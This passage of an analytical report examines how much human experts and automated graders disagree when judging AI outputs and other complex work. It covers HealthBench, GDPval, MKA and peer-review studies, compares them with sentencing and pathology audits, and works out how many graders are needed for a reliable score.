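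The comparison in *JHealthBench-L* favours automated graders for another reason. Two physicians marking the same AI answers agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51 and an F1 score of 0.756. Nine automated graders had F1 scores between 0.795 and 0.851. But *JHealthBench-L* compared the automated graders with the final labels, set after a group that included physicians had settled the disagreements, and compared the physicians only with each other. If the final label always matched at least one of the two physicians' verdicts, a physician would have matched it about 88% of the time on average (75.6% plus half of the other 24.4%). That figure somewhat overstates the physicians' accuracy, because their own verdicts helped determine the labels.

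Automated graders can also differ far more in severity than physicians do. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) tested five models on 6,853 HealthBench cases to find a grader for a medical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar. GPT-5 gave "met" verdicts nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians, who gave them 77% of the time, while the largest open models were too lenient. A typical physician differs from the average by six or seven points. Using one automated grader for a whole test can therefore introduce a large bias, whereas differences among a group of physicians would partly cancel out.

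High overall agreement can hide this problem. A grader that marked every criterion "met" would have matched 85.2% of the verdicts on which Ren's physicians agreed. Llama-4 Maverick matched 88.7% but recognised only 45% of the criteria that the physicians had marked "not met". GPT-5 recognised 82% of those criteria but matched only 71.8% of verdicts overall. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, which matched 81.6% overall and had the rate of "met" verdicts closest to the physicians'.

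The choice of grader can also change a chatbot's published score. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that the same gpt-oss-120b answers scored 59.9% on HealthBench with Gemma-4-31B as the grader and 69.3% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. OpenAI had reported 53.0% for the model with GPT-4.1 as the grader, but for a separately generated set of answers. Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the detailed criteria and stricter on the consensus criteria, so subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't make the two graders' scores comparable.

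An automated grader's verdicts can also change between runs. When Hisada and colleagues had their main automated grader mark the same answers against the same criteria again, 7.3% of the verdicts changed.

A model and a clinician can give the same verdict for different reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined answers that both an automated grader and clinicians had judged incomplete. The reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of these cases. In one, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the model's was missing advice about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The study's HealthBench evidence is weaker because the researchers used GPT-4.1 to apply the physicians' criteria instead of collecting new verdicts from clinicians.

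## Professionals judging long work products made by AI

A physician marking a HealthBench answer read a short text and decided whether it met one criterion. An accountant judging a spreadsheet or a lawyer judging a memo has to weigh accuracy, completeness and presentation, often without instructions on how much each should count. This takes much longer, so researchers have less data on it and rarely give one piece of work to more than three experts.

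### GDPval's head-to-head comparisons

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on 1,320 tasks of the kind professionals do on a computer, drawn from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own jobs and supplied their own finished work for each, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design drawing. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, which took a professional nearly seven hours each on average.

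Other experts in the same occupation graded the work. They received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabeled work products, which they ranked. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the human's work, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons.

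Asking graders to compare two products instead of scoring each one removes most level noise, because a harsh grader is harsh on both. Some level noise can remain in GDPval, where one product always came from a person and the other from an AI, because an expert who dislikes the way AI models write could mark them down every time. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files, but Patwardhan and colleagues concede that experts may still have recognised some models, since OpenAI's used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

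These comparisons leave plenty of room for pattern noise. Claude's strength was appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5's was accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Two experts could agree on every strength and weakness of two products and still choose different winners, because only one of them considers a wrong total worse than an ugly slide.

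### Ties, chance and the 71%

GDPval reports 70.8% agreement among its experts, but unlike the agreement rate used elsewhere in this report, this figure includes partial credit when only one of two experts calls a tie. A verdict counts as 1 if the expert prefers the AI's work, 0 if the expert prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is 1 minus the gap between their verdicts. If one expert prefers the AI's work, another calls it a tie and a third prefers the human's, the three pairs score 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their agreement is therefore 33%, although no two gave the same verdict. OpenAI averages the pairs for each work product and then averages across work products.

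Patwardhan and colleagues don't report a kappa, arguing that such statistics are less directly applicable to ordered scores like 0, 0.5 and 1. That is a weak reason, because weighted kappa handles ordered scores, and with the simplest weights it measures agreement exactly as GDPval does.

We can estimate the agreement expected by chance from the win rates, which the paper gives for five of the models. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, so two experts choosing at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time, nearly always in favour of the human. For Claude Opus 4.1 they would agree 50% of the time. The average over the five models is about 59%, which gives a kappa of (0.71 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59), or roughly 0.3. This estimate ignores the difference between ties and wins and leaves out two models, but the true figure is probably close. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, partly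 because their work was easier to tell from a professional's, as the paper points out, and partly because chance agreement was higher.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five points less often than the experts agreed with each other. If chance alone would produce about 59% agreement, the experts beat chance by 12 points and the automated grader by only 7. The grader was built on GPT-5 and agreed with experts less about the work of OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because models often favour their own output. OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading GDPval.

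A separate exercise gives a rough check on the 71% agreement rate. OpenAI took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to the human and asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was. In 23% of ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. This is close to the 24% or so we would expect if experts disagree 29% of the time, given that GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons. The experts might have reversed more losses if the answer options hadn't revealed that a colleague had preferred the human's work. About half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", so many of these losses were probably close.

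Disagreement of this size also affects the win rates, assuming one product in each pair really is better. If a model's work is better than the human's on 30% of tasks, and experts recognise the better product 80% of the time, the model will win 38% of comparisons (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). Noise pulls every win rate towards 50%, so it makes a model that trails professionals look closer to them than it is. Collecting more verdicts of the same quality would make the estimate of 38% more precise but wouldn't move it towards 30%.

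### Pairs of research reports

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger dataset of 5,651 pairs of long AI-written research reports. Both reports in a pair answer the same open-ended question. For each pair, three experts from a pool of 16 independently chose the report they preferred overall, considering its usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit with the question.

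Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as in GDPval, but kappa was higher, at 0.43, because less agreement was expected by chance. In GDPval the human's work usually won, so experts could often agree just by favouring it. Neither report in these pairs had such an advantage, so chance agreement was only 50%.

The two reports in each pair were also unusually close in quality. Lv and colleagues discarded reports with obvious factual errors or muddled citations and kept only the best two for each question, because they wanted the comparisons for training AI and easy ones are of little use for that. Experts would have agreed more if they had compared a good report with a poor one.

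Agreement varied by topic, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.48 for science and technology, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. That is about 75% agreement for law and 67% for the arts, a real but modest gap. Lv and colleagues attribute it to legal questions being easier to verify, but it may instead be that the two reports on a legal question tended to differ more in quality. The result is also weak evidence of how much lawyers agree. All 16 experts had at least a master's degree, but they rotated across the questions, so many probably judged reports outside their own field.

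The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well any AI could predict the experts' preferences. That doesn't follow, because the AI has to predict the majority vote of three experts, not the vote of one. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and two very different situations could produce that figure:

- In every pair, about 83% of experts would prefer the same report. An AI that always picked the more popular report would match the majority of three 92% of the time.
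- Experts all agree on 44% of pairs and might as well toss a coin on the rest. No AI could then match the majority more than 72% of the time.

Three votes per pair are not enough to distinguish these two situations. The difference matters to anyone considering hiring more graders, because extra votes would reveal a clear favourite in the first situation but never in the second.

### High agreement with a low kappa

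In GDPval and the report comparisons, graders give one overall preference. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists narrower questions about 2,960 criticisms from human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For each criticism, a scientist first decided whether it was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance on three levels. For correct criticisms that were at least marginally significant, the scientist also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently assessed the criticisms.

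The table sets their agreement beside the two earlier studies. The chance figures for GDPval and the peer reviews are estimates.

| What the experts judged | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: which work product is better | 71% | 59% | about 0.3 |
| Research reports: which report is better | 71% | 50% | 0.43 |
| Peer reviews: whether a criticism is correct | 86% | 80% | 0.28 |
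| Peer reviews: how significant it is | 60% | 42% | 0.31 |
| Peer reviews: whether it has enough evidence | 88% | 86% | 0.12 |

The scientists mostly agreed on whether a criticism was correct and often disagreed on whether it mattered, as measured by raw agreement. Their kappa scores were about the same for both questions.

We can reconstruct the judgments of correctness from the published figures. Of the 908 criticisms that two scientists assessed, 743 went on to be judged for significance, apparently because both scientists had called them correct. The scientists agreed on about 779 criticisms, so they must both have called about 36 incorrect and disagreed on the other 129 or so. These counts reproduce the published kappa of 0.28. Each scientist called about 89% of the criticisms correct, so they would have agreed on 80% by chance.

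Kappa is low because the scientists often disagreed about the rarer verdict. When one scientist called a criticism correct, the other agreed 92% of the time, compared with only 36% when one called it incorrect. The same calculation for evidence suggests that a second scientist agreed with a verdict of "not enough" only about 18% of the time.

Kim and colleagues prefer a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which assumes that little agreement happens by chance when nearly all answers are the same. For correctness, it puts chance agreement at 20% instead of 80%. AC1 is 0.82 for correctness, which they label "almost perfect", and 0.44 for significance. Neither statistic is wrong, but they suit different purposes. The 86% is enough for someone who wants to know whether another scientist would give a typical criticism the same verdict. But people usually pay for grading to find the bad criticisms.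 For that, the 36% matters more, and "almost perfect" is a misleading description of it.

This problem will grow as AI improves. If a model's work has fewer faults, graders will say "fine" more often, so their raw agreement will rise even if they get no better at spotting the faults that remain.

### Near-perfect agreement on detailed criteria

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind published in November, produced a very different result. Its tasks require an AI to read material such as blueprints, charts and medical scans, and usually to deliver a finished file. Each task has a rubric, with an average of 71 criteria. To test the grading, three experts who didn't know which model had done the work marked the criteria for 50 work products as pass or fail. They agreed 99.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.996. An automated grader agreed with them 96.2% of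 the time.

Splitting the work into yes-or-no questions can't be the whole explanation, because HealthBench's physicians also answered yes-or-no questions and agreed only 78% of the time. MKA's criteria also state what counts as a pass. When a criterion gives the correct value and how far an answer may differ from it, the grader has very little left to decide.

Experts do agree more on questions like that, even when the same people judge the same documents. In *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026), three experts read 24 scientific papers. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was 0.92 for which research method a paper used and 0.75 for how credibly the researchers had applied it.

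The choice of criteria may also have helped MKA a little. Singh and colleagues had the experts mark only criteria weighted at least 3 out of 5, about half of the total, to concentrate on substantive requirements. This may have left out some vaguer ones. They also removed redundant passes from high-scoring work, which would if anything make agreement harder by taking out easy cases.

Even so, 99.8% is surprisingly high for people working independently. If the experts' mistakes were independent, each expert made about one mistake per thousand verdicts. If the 50 tasks had rubrics of typical length, the experts marked fewer than 1,900 criteria and disagreed on about half a dozen. To reach those verdicts, they had to open the files, find the right figures and compare them with the source material. Three people would probably misread a cell or overlook a paragraph more often than that, however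 clear the criteria were.

Singh and colleagues write that the experts graded independently, but they don't explain how they ensured it. Somebody may have checked the verdicts and sent unusual ones back for correction. The experts may also have relied on the same AI tool or the same answer key, since the people who wrote the rubrics had justified nearly every criterion in writing. There is no evidence that any of this happened, but each would raise agreement even if the experts had not reached the same conclusion separately. The researchers could publish the verdicts as the experts first entered them, to show whether any were changed later. They could also plant a few known errors in the work and see whether all three experts caught them.

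If the experts shared an answer key, the result would still show that people can apply the criteria consistently, but it would be weaker evidence that three experts would have reached the same verdicts on their own.

### Experts who write their own rubrics

All three MKA experts marked each product against the same rubric. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) had each expert write their own, which is closer to ordinary grading. The benchmark, published in July 2026, consists of 615 questions from business-school cases, and an AI normally grades the answers against a rubric based on the instructor's solution. To check the AI's grading, three people with experience of grading business cases each wrote rubrics for the same ten questions, then marked the same AI answers. They wrote their rubrics using the case and the instructor's solution,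 before seeing the AI's answer or the automated rubric.

In the most extreme case, their scores for one answer ranged from 0% to 100%. Of the 30 pairs of scores, 16 were more than ten percentage points apart. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and two graders' rubrics for the same question differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria.

Ten answers and three graders are too few to show how often scores diverge this much, but a slightly larger study also found wide disagreement. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored 75 skills for AI agents that help with medical research, without agreed examples of what a given score should look like. Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by as much as 50.6, and a single expert's score had a reliability of only 0.30.

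The business graders disagreed even though they had the instructor's solution as a guide to what a good answer contained. They still had to decide which parts of it to turn into criteria and how much an answer had to include to earn each point. Most real work has no model solution, and without one their rubrics would probably have differed more.

### Whether a rubric removes noise or moves it

Two graders can agree on every fact about an answer and still give it opposite scores because their rubrics cover different things. Suppose an AI is asked whether a company should expand into Europe. Its answer estimates the size of the market, describes the competitors and calculates when the company would break even, but it ignores regulation and timing and makes no recommendation. The answer scores 100% on a rubric that covers the market, the competitors and the break-even point, and 0% on one that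 covers regulation, timing and a clear recommendation.

Patel and colleagues don't show the rubrics behind their own 0% and 100%, so the difference could also have come from one grader marking more strictly. Peer review is better evidence that experts differ in what they look for. Kim and colleagues estimate that when two human reviewers read the same paper, only about 26% of one reviewer's criticisms also appear in the other's review. (They used an AI model to match the criticisms and corrected for its errors.) Yet when two scientists look at the same criticism, they agree on whether it is correct 86% of the time.

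The effect on final decisions can be large. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, where two committees independently reviewed the same tenth or so of the submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted.

When all graders use the same rubric, this kind of disagreement disappears from the scores because one person has decided what counts for everyone. If that person leaves out something important, every grader does too, and what would have been noise becomes bias, as could happen under the sentencing guidelines.

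A rubric can miss what experts value. When Lv and colleagues had AI models score pairs of research reports against a human-written general rubric, the report that experts preferred got the higher score only 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. The figure rose to 60.8% with rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question, and to 65.7% with the best rubrics from a model trained on the experts' preferences. The AI graders' mistakes in applying the general rubric may explain some of its failure, but AI graders also applied the question-specific rubrics, so the choice of criteria evidently mattered too.

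GDPval may have a similar problem, now that its 220 public tasks have rubrics written by experts. Singh and colleagues used these rubrics to grade Gemini 4 Carbon, a recent Google model, which earned 88.1% of the points. Without its tool for viewing images, it earned 88.2%. They conclude that the model could find the important information in GDPval's files without viewing images. These scores can't be compared with Claude's 47.6%, which is the share of comparisons it won or tied.

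The experts who compared work products in 2025 cared about how the work looked. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and its win rate rose by five points after OpenAI instructed it to check its work more thoroughly, including by looking at the finished pages. If appearance still matters that much to experts, a rubric that gives a model the same score whether or not it can see its own slides may not fully measure appearance. Newer models may also have learned to format documents well without looking at them. New comparisons by experts would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

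A professional with at least five years' experience wrote each MKA rubric and gave every criterion a weight, and a second expert in the same job reviewed the task. A review like this should catch errors, but it is less likely to bring out different priorities, because experts seem willing to approve criteria they wouldn't have chosen themselves. After writing their own rubrics, the business graders rated all of the automated ones acceptable or mainly acceptable, although their own scores often differed widely.

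How much this matters for a benchmark depends on whether the choices made by the people writing the criteria vary at random. The four models that Singh and colleagues tested earned between 69.3% and 73.3% of the available points. If one writer emphasises calculations and another layout, the differences will largely cancel over 200 tasks, but a preference they all share won't. Asking for objective criteria gives them a reason to share one, because it is much easier to write a criterion for whether a report contains the right total than for whether its argument would persuade a client.

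Fixing the criteria makes most sense when somebody is entitled to choose them. If an employer decides that a report must include certain figures, graders who mark it by other figures they would have preferred are measuring the wrong thing. People can also read and criticise a written rubric, which they usually can't do with an expert's private sense of what matters. The case for fixing the criteria is weaker when a developer wants to know whether professionals in general would be satisfied with the work, because the answer depends on their own priorities, which the rubric replaces.

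To measure how much noise a rubric shifts from the marking to the choice of criteria, several experts would have to write rubrics for the same task independently, then each mark the same work with every rubric. Differences between graders using the same rubric would show how much noise remains in the marking, and differences between one grader's scores on different rubrics would show how much comes from the choice of criteria. The MKA study changed only the grader, while the business study changed both the grader and the rubric, so we can't tell how much of the business study's gap between 0% and 100% came from each.

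## What the audits have in common and where they differ

The audits so far express noise in dollars, years, diagnoses and verdicts. The reliability of a single judgment is the closest thing to a common scale. For yes-or-no verdicts, kappa is almost equal to this reliability, so the table uses kappa where reliability can't be calculated directly from the published figures.

| Who judged | Cases | Scale | Published result | Reliability of one judgment |
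|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 insurance underwriters | 4 files | Premium in dollars | Median relative difference 55% | Unknown |
| 68 claims adjusters | 6 files | Cost in dollars | Median relative difference 43% | Unknown |
| 50 federal judges, 1974 | 20 defendants | Prison or not | Every sentence | 0.37 |
| 208 federal judges, 1979 | 16 offenders on cards | Years in prison | Cases explain 45% of variation | 0.46 |
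| 115 pathologists | 240 breast biopsies | Four diagnoses | 70% agreement | 0.58 |
| 187 pathologists | 240 skin lesions | Five classes | 55% agreement | 0.42 |
| Clinicians in the DSM-5 trials | Adults at four centres | Major depression or not | Kappa 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 186 physicians (HealthBench) | 29,511 AI answers, one criterion each | Met or not met | Split on 22.5% of cases | 0.39 |
| Experts in 44 occupations (GDPval) | 220 tasks | Better, worse or tied | 71% agreement, with partial credit for ties | About 0.3 |
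| 16 experts | 5,651 pairs of AI research reports | Which is better | 71% agreement | 0.43 |
| 3 experts (MKA) | 50 AI work products | Pass or fail on each criterion | 99.8% agreement | 0.996 |
| 12,649 scientists (H1 Connect) | 193,128 published papers | Three grades | Papers explain 18% of variation | 0.18 |

Most of the chance-corrected agreement figures lie between about 0.3 and 0.6. A physician grading an AI answer on one criterion is about as reliable as a judge in 1974 deciding whether to send someone to prison. GDPval's figure is lower than the research reports' only because its chance agreement was higher. If chance agreement were 50%, as it would be for two products of similar quality, GDPval's figure would also be about 0.42. About 0.4 is therefore a reasonable working figure for one expert comparing two similar work products.

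### Why the figures compare only loosely

The mix of cases affects reliability, as the 1979 survey of judges shows. The same calculation, applied to each type of sentence in the tables that Clancy and colleagues published, puts a single judge's reliability at 0.46 for prison terms, 0.04 for fines and 0.01 for periods of supervision.

The judges set prison terms and supervision periods from the same 16 cards in the same interview. The average supervision period hardly changed from one offender to the next, so nearly all the variation in supervision came from the judges. Measured in years, though, they were less noisy about supervision (about 2.7 years) than about prison (4.3 years). Any ranking of professions by reliability therefore depends partly on which cases the researchers chose.

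Dividing the noise by the average judgment puts premiums and prison terms on one scale. The judges' noise of 4.3 years was 61% of their average term of 7 years, and the underwriters' standard deviation was about 58% of the average premium, so the two groups were about equally noisy by this measure. The physicians' noise has no equivalent percentage because verdicts such as "not met" are not numbers.

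Differences in design also affect the figures in the table. The DSM-5 figure may partly reflect changes in the patients, and comparisons of two products leave out most level noise. Most of the pathologists' disagreements were between neighbouring diagnoses, but their kappas count these as full disagreements. With so many differences, a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 between two rows means little.

### Scientists rating published papers

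H1 Connect is a website where invited scientists recommend published biomedical papers. Ward and colleagues' July 2026 study used its records to examine how experts judge other people's complex work. Each scientist rates a paper "good", "very good" or "exceptional", with written guidance on what the grades mean. For example, "exceptional" is for work that defines or changes a field, and "good" is for a solid paper that will interest specialists. Most scientists also attach tags, such as "new finding" or "technical advance".

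In the simplest analysis, differences between the papers account for 18% of the variation in ratings, and differences in the scientists' overall severity (level noise) account for 26%. The remaining 56% is pattern noise, including occasion noise. Level noise is therefore about a third of the noise variance, close to its share in the judges' prison terms.

Ward and colleagues' most striking result, that scientists account for 61% of the variation and papers and journals for 7%, is much less secure. It comes from a model in which each scientist can weight a paper's tagged attributes differently. These differences in weighting are supposed to explain about half of all the variation, but adding them improved the model's fit only about a quarter as much as adding the journals, which explained 5%.

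One possible reason is that the researchers added up the differences in weights without allowing for how much the attributes vary from paper to paper. A scientist's unusual enthusiasm for technical advances affects few ratings if few papers contain one. If so, and if the model does explain the reported 42% of the variation, the scientists account for about 28% and the papers and journals for 13%. That is close to the result without the weights (25% and 15%), but the researchers don't give enough detail to confirm this explanation.

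The tags also may not reliably show what each scientist values, because the scientists chose them. Someone who uses "technical advance" only for papers she plans to call exceptional will appear to value technical advances highly, even if she rates papers as her colleagues do. When Ward and colleagues shuffled the tags, the share that the weights explained fell from 49% to 0.6%. This shows that the link between tags and ratings differs between scientists, but it doesn't explain why.

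The 26% for severity may also be too high, because scientists chose what to rate and most papers had only one rater. The figure was lower in a smaller set of about 77,000 ratings, where every paper had at least two raters and every rater had judged at least two papers. The ratings are also signed and public, so a scientist could read a colleague's rating before giving their own, which would make agreement look higher than it was.

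The papers that the scientists rated covered a narrow range of quality, so even their reliability of 0.18 doesn't show that they are worse judges than the others in the table. Employee ratings have similarly low reliability. According to strategy+business, *Noise* attributes 70% to 80% of the variation in performance appraisals to noise, which implies a reliability of 0.2 to 0.3.

Ward and colleagues also tested whether ratings depended on the gender or country of the authors and raters. These factors explained less than 1% of the variation. They conclude that "the problem is noise, not bias." That conclusion is too broad, because they could test only for the biases they had data on. If nearly all the scientists overrate fashionable topics, for instance, their ratings will agree and the analysis will count their shared error as a real difference between papers.

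### Pattern noise usually exceeds level noise

Level noise made up about 4% of the noise variance among HealthBench's physicians, a tenth in the 1974 judges' rankings, and about a third in both the prison terms and the ratings of papers.

AI models show pattern noise too. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) compared four models' judgments about what an automated checker can verify. No model was consistently the most cautious, so a developer couldn't always get the most cautious judgment by relying on a single model.

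The exceptions mostly involve scales on which each person has to decide what counts as a lot. Level noise made up slightly more than half of the noise variance for periods of supervision in the 1979 survey. It made up about 80% when Clancy and colleagues converted whole sentences into severity scores, though their nearly circular method exaggerates the figure. Radiologists differed greatly in how readily they flagged a mammogram as suspicious. HealthBench's physicians, by contrast, had a written criterion and only two possible answers, which left them less room to be generally harsh or lenient.

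Pattern noise also looks large because few audits can separate it from occasion noise. In the prison survey, the two together made up 65% of the noise variance. If half of that was occasion noise, stable disagreement between judges about particular offenders made up about a third of the total, no more than level noise did. The audits therefore support the claim that differences in individuals' overall harshness cause only a minority of the noise, but they don't show that stable disagreement about particular cases causes most of it.

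### Agreement is high on clear cases and low on borderline ones

Breast pathologists agreed with the expert panel and with their own earlier readings far more often on invasive cancer than on atypia. The AI models in *Not Self-Decidable* had kappas of 0.92 to 0.99 on clear material and 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text.

In *The ICUPASS Study*, 84 intensive-care staff in the English West Midlands read descriptions of ten patients and rated on a ten-point scale how likely they would be to admit each one. Their ratings varied most for the ambiguous patients. Some of that difference is automatic, because if everyone would certainly admit a patient, all the ratings will be near the top of the scale. The finding is also circular if researchers call a case borderline because people disagreed about it. The surgeons' survey in the review by Dlugos and colleagues is better evidence, because it included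 separate control cases. Surgeons were nearly unanimous on almost all the control cases, but agreement exceeded 90% on only five of the 19 test cases.

Even ordinary cases can divide experts. In the 1974 sentencing study, judges disagreed about whether to impose prison in most cases, although the researchers had avoided unusual ones. An uncertain subject doesn't always make a case borderline either, since genuine medical uncertainty didn't cause disagreement among HealthBench's physicians.

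It would help to know in advance which cases will divide the experts, but how well this can be predicted depends on the material. Borgohain and Mariathas predicted disagreement from features of HealthBench cases with an area under the curve of 0.58. They cite a study of eye scans from people with diabetes in which software achieved 0.78.

### People underestimate the variation, and experience does little to reduce it

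Insurance executives and Swiss Re's underwriters both greatly underestimated how much their staff or colleagues disagreed. These are the only audits here that compare a numerical guess with the measured disagreement, and both come from insurance. People could easily misjudge a relative difference because it is an unfamiliar statistic, though that alone wouldn't explain why both groups guessed too low.

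Some other professionals knew they had a problem. In a survey cited by Clancy and colleagues, a majority of federal judges said that unfair sentencing disparities existed at least to some extent. The judges of the Second Circuit organised the 1974 experiment themselves, and one of them calls it a "familiar view" that disparity is a major evil in the foreword to Partridge and Eldridge's report. Pathologists reading breast slides often wanted a second opinion. None of these professionals had to estimate how much they disagreed, so they may still have underestimated it.

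Years in the job made little difference to how much underwriters or judges disagreed. Clancy and colleagues also found that years on the bench had no significant effect on a judge's average prison term. In *The ICUPASS Study*, the consultants and senior registrars who decide on admissions gave ratings similar, on average, to those of other staff. They reported less stress about their decisions, much as the underwriter in *Noise* grew more confident with experience. Similar averages don't prove that the senior doctors agreed with one another, but the study reports substantial variation even among experienced clinicians.

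The exceptions are people who often do one narrow task. Pathologists who see many breast cases a week and radiologists who routinely read mammograms were somewhat more accurate than their colleagues, although neither study measured agreement between colleagues. Frequent practice may help more than years of service, but people who are better at a task may also be given more of it.

### Specific criteria raise agreement when they leave little to interpret

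MKA's experts agreed almost perfectly on criteria that state what counts as a pass, though there are doubts about how independently they worked. A written protocol made oncologists' outlines of lymph nodes more similar, and judges' average sentences differed less after the sentencing guidelines took effect. But HealthBench's physicians also had written criteria, and their reliability was only 0.39.

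Psychiatry shows both the promise and the limits of specific criteria. The DSM's list of symptoms wasn't enough to make clinicians agree about depression, so researchers have tried specifying the interview as well. *Navigating young minds*, which tested a Greek version of a standard psychiatric interview for children and adolescents, reports a kappa of 0.84 for depression, based on 18 cases. That figure can't be right if the 85% agreement rate printed beside it is correct, because two interviewers who agree on 85% of yes-or-no diagnoses can have a kappa of about 0.7 at most. Even 0.7 would be a large improvement on 0.28, though the patients and procedures were different.

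*Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* describes a more demanding test, in which trained interviewers gave 60 people a standardised, computer-assisted interview. About nine days later, a second interviewer who didn't know the first result repeated it. Kappa was 0.90 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.30 for social anxiety disorder. With so few people, the figure for any one disorder is imprecise. Still, asking the same questions both times evidently didn't ensure that a person got the same diagnosis.

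Disagreement seems to depend on how much a person must still interpret after reading the criterion. A grader can check whether a report gives the right total by looking at the total, but a clinician deciding whether someone's anxiety is severe enough to count as a disorder has to choose a threshold, which the patient may meet one week and not the next. Vague wording explains only part of the disagreement, since missing information about the patient predicted disagreement in HealthBench better than the wording of the criteria did.

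### What is different about grading AI work

Like sentencing judges and many doctors, experts who grade AI work often have no outcome to check their verdicts against. Dlugos and colleagues point out that even a prediction can be impossible to test. A doctor who chooses one treatment never learns how the same patient would have done on another. Likewise, a company that follows one AI-written strategy report never learns what would have happened if it had followed the one its expert rejected. Without feedback, graders can grow more confident but no more accurate, as underwriters apparently do.

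Some AI outputs can be tested by running a program, recomputing the totals in a spreadsheet or having software check a mathematical proof. Comparing graders' verdicts with the test results would reveal errors that all the graders share and give them the quick feedback that underwriters lack. But these tests cover only part of the work. They don't show whether other programmers could easily maintain the program or whether a report with correct totals is persuasive.

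Developers can also change the rules faster than courts can. The federal sentencing guidelines took about three years to prepare, and nobody repeated the 1974 experiment under them. A developer can rewrite an ambiguous criterion in a day, give the same stored answers to new graders and see whether agreement improves.

AI work also changes quickly, so an audit of its grading can soon be out of date. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its documents more carefully, it stopped producing the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Graders easily agree on faults like that, and once those faults disappear, only harder judgments remain. GDPval's experts already agreed most about the weakest models. If new models produce work that is closer in quality, the same graders will be less reliable even if they are just as careful.

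## How many graders a piece of AI work needs

A single expert's verdict on a piece of AI work has a reliability of about 0.4, so it contains more noise than information. Averaging several experts' scores or taking a vote can reduce the noise. The number of experts needed depends on what the verdict is for, and for some pieces of work no number is enough.

### Averaging independent scores

Suppose single graders' scores for a set of work products have a variance of 1. If their reliability is r, real differences between the products contribute r of that variance, and noise contributes the other 1 − r. Averaging n graders leaves the real differences alone and divides the noise variance by n, as long as the graders' errors are unrelated. The reliability of the average, R, is therefore

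R = r / (r + (1 − r)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of graders needed to reach a chosen R:

n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

For experts choosing between two similar work products, r is about 0.42. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes 0.8 × 0.58 / (0.42 × 0.2) = 5.5 graders, or six in practice. Reaching 0.9 takes 12.4, or 13 in practice. Three graders, the usual number in studies of long work products, reach only 0.68.

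At a reliability of 0.8, the standard deviation of the remaining noise is half that of the real differences between products. With a single grader, reliability is 0.42 and the noise is slightly larger than the real differences.

| Who judges | Reliability of one grader | Graders for 0.8 | Graders for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists rating published papers | 0.18 | 19 | 41 |
| Experts scoring AI agents' medical research skills | 0.30 | 10 | 21 |
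| Physicians marking one HealthBench criterion | 0.39 | 7 | 15 |
| Experts choosing between similar work products | 0.42 | 6 | 13 |
| Pathologists reading breast biopsies | 0.58 | 3 | 7 |

The right r for the formula depends on how the scores will be used. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated scores for 120 written requests by learners of English. One human rater has a reliability of 0.69, and the average of three has 0.87, as the formula predicts. These figures cover only the ranking of the requests. If the same raters mark everything, a rater's overall severity doesn't affect that ranking, but it does matter if the scores decide who passes. Including Kishore's figure for severity lowers the reliabilities to 0.62 for one rater and 0.83 for three.

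Asking the same grader again helps less than asking someone new, because a second verdict from one person averages out only occasion noise. Suppose r is 0.42 and occasion noise makes up 70% of the noise variance, roughly the share found for pathologists and surgeons. Two verdicts from one grader would have a reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.59 for one verdict from each of two graders. The same holds for AI graders. In Kishore's simulation, running one model five times with the same prompt raised reliability from 0.74 to 0.78, while running three different models once each raised it to 0.87.

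### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the graders share. If the shared bias is 5 points and the noise is 10 points on a 100-point scale, the error equation gives one grader a mean squared error of 25 + 100 = 125. Averaging four graders' scores lowers it to 25 + 25 = 50, but adding more graders can never bring it below 25.

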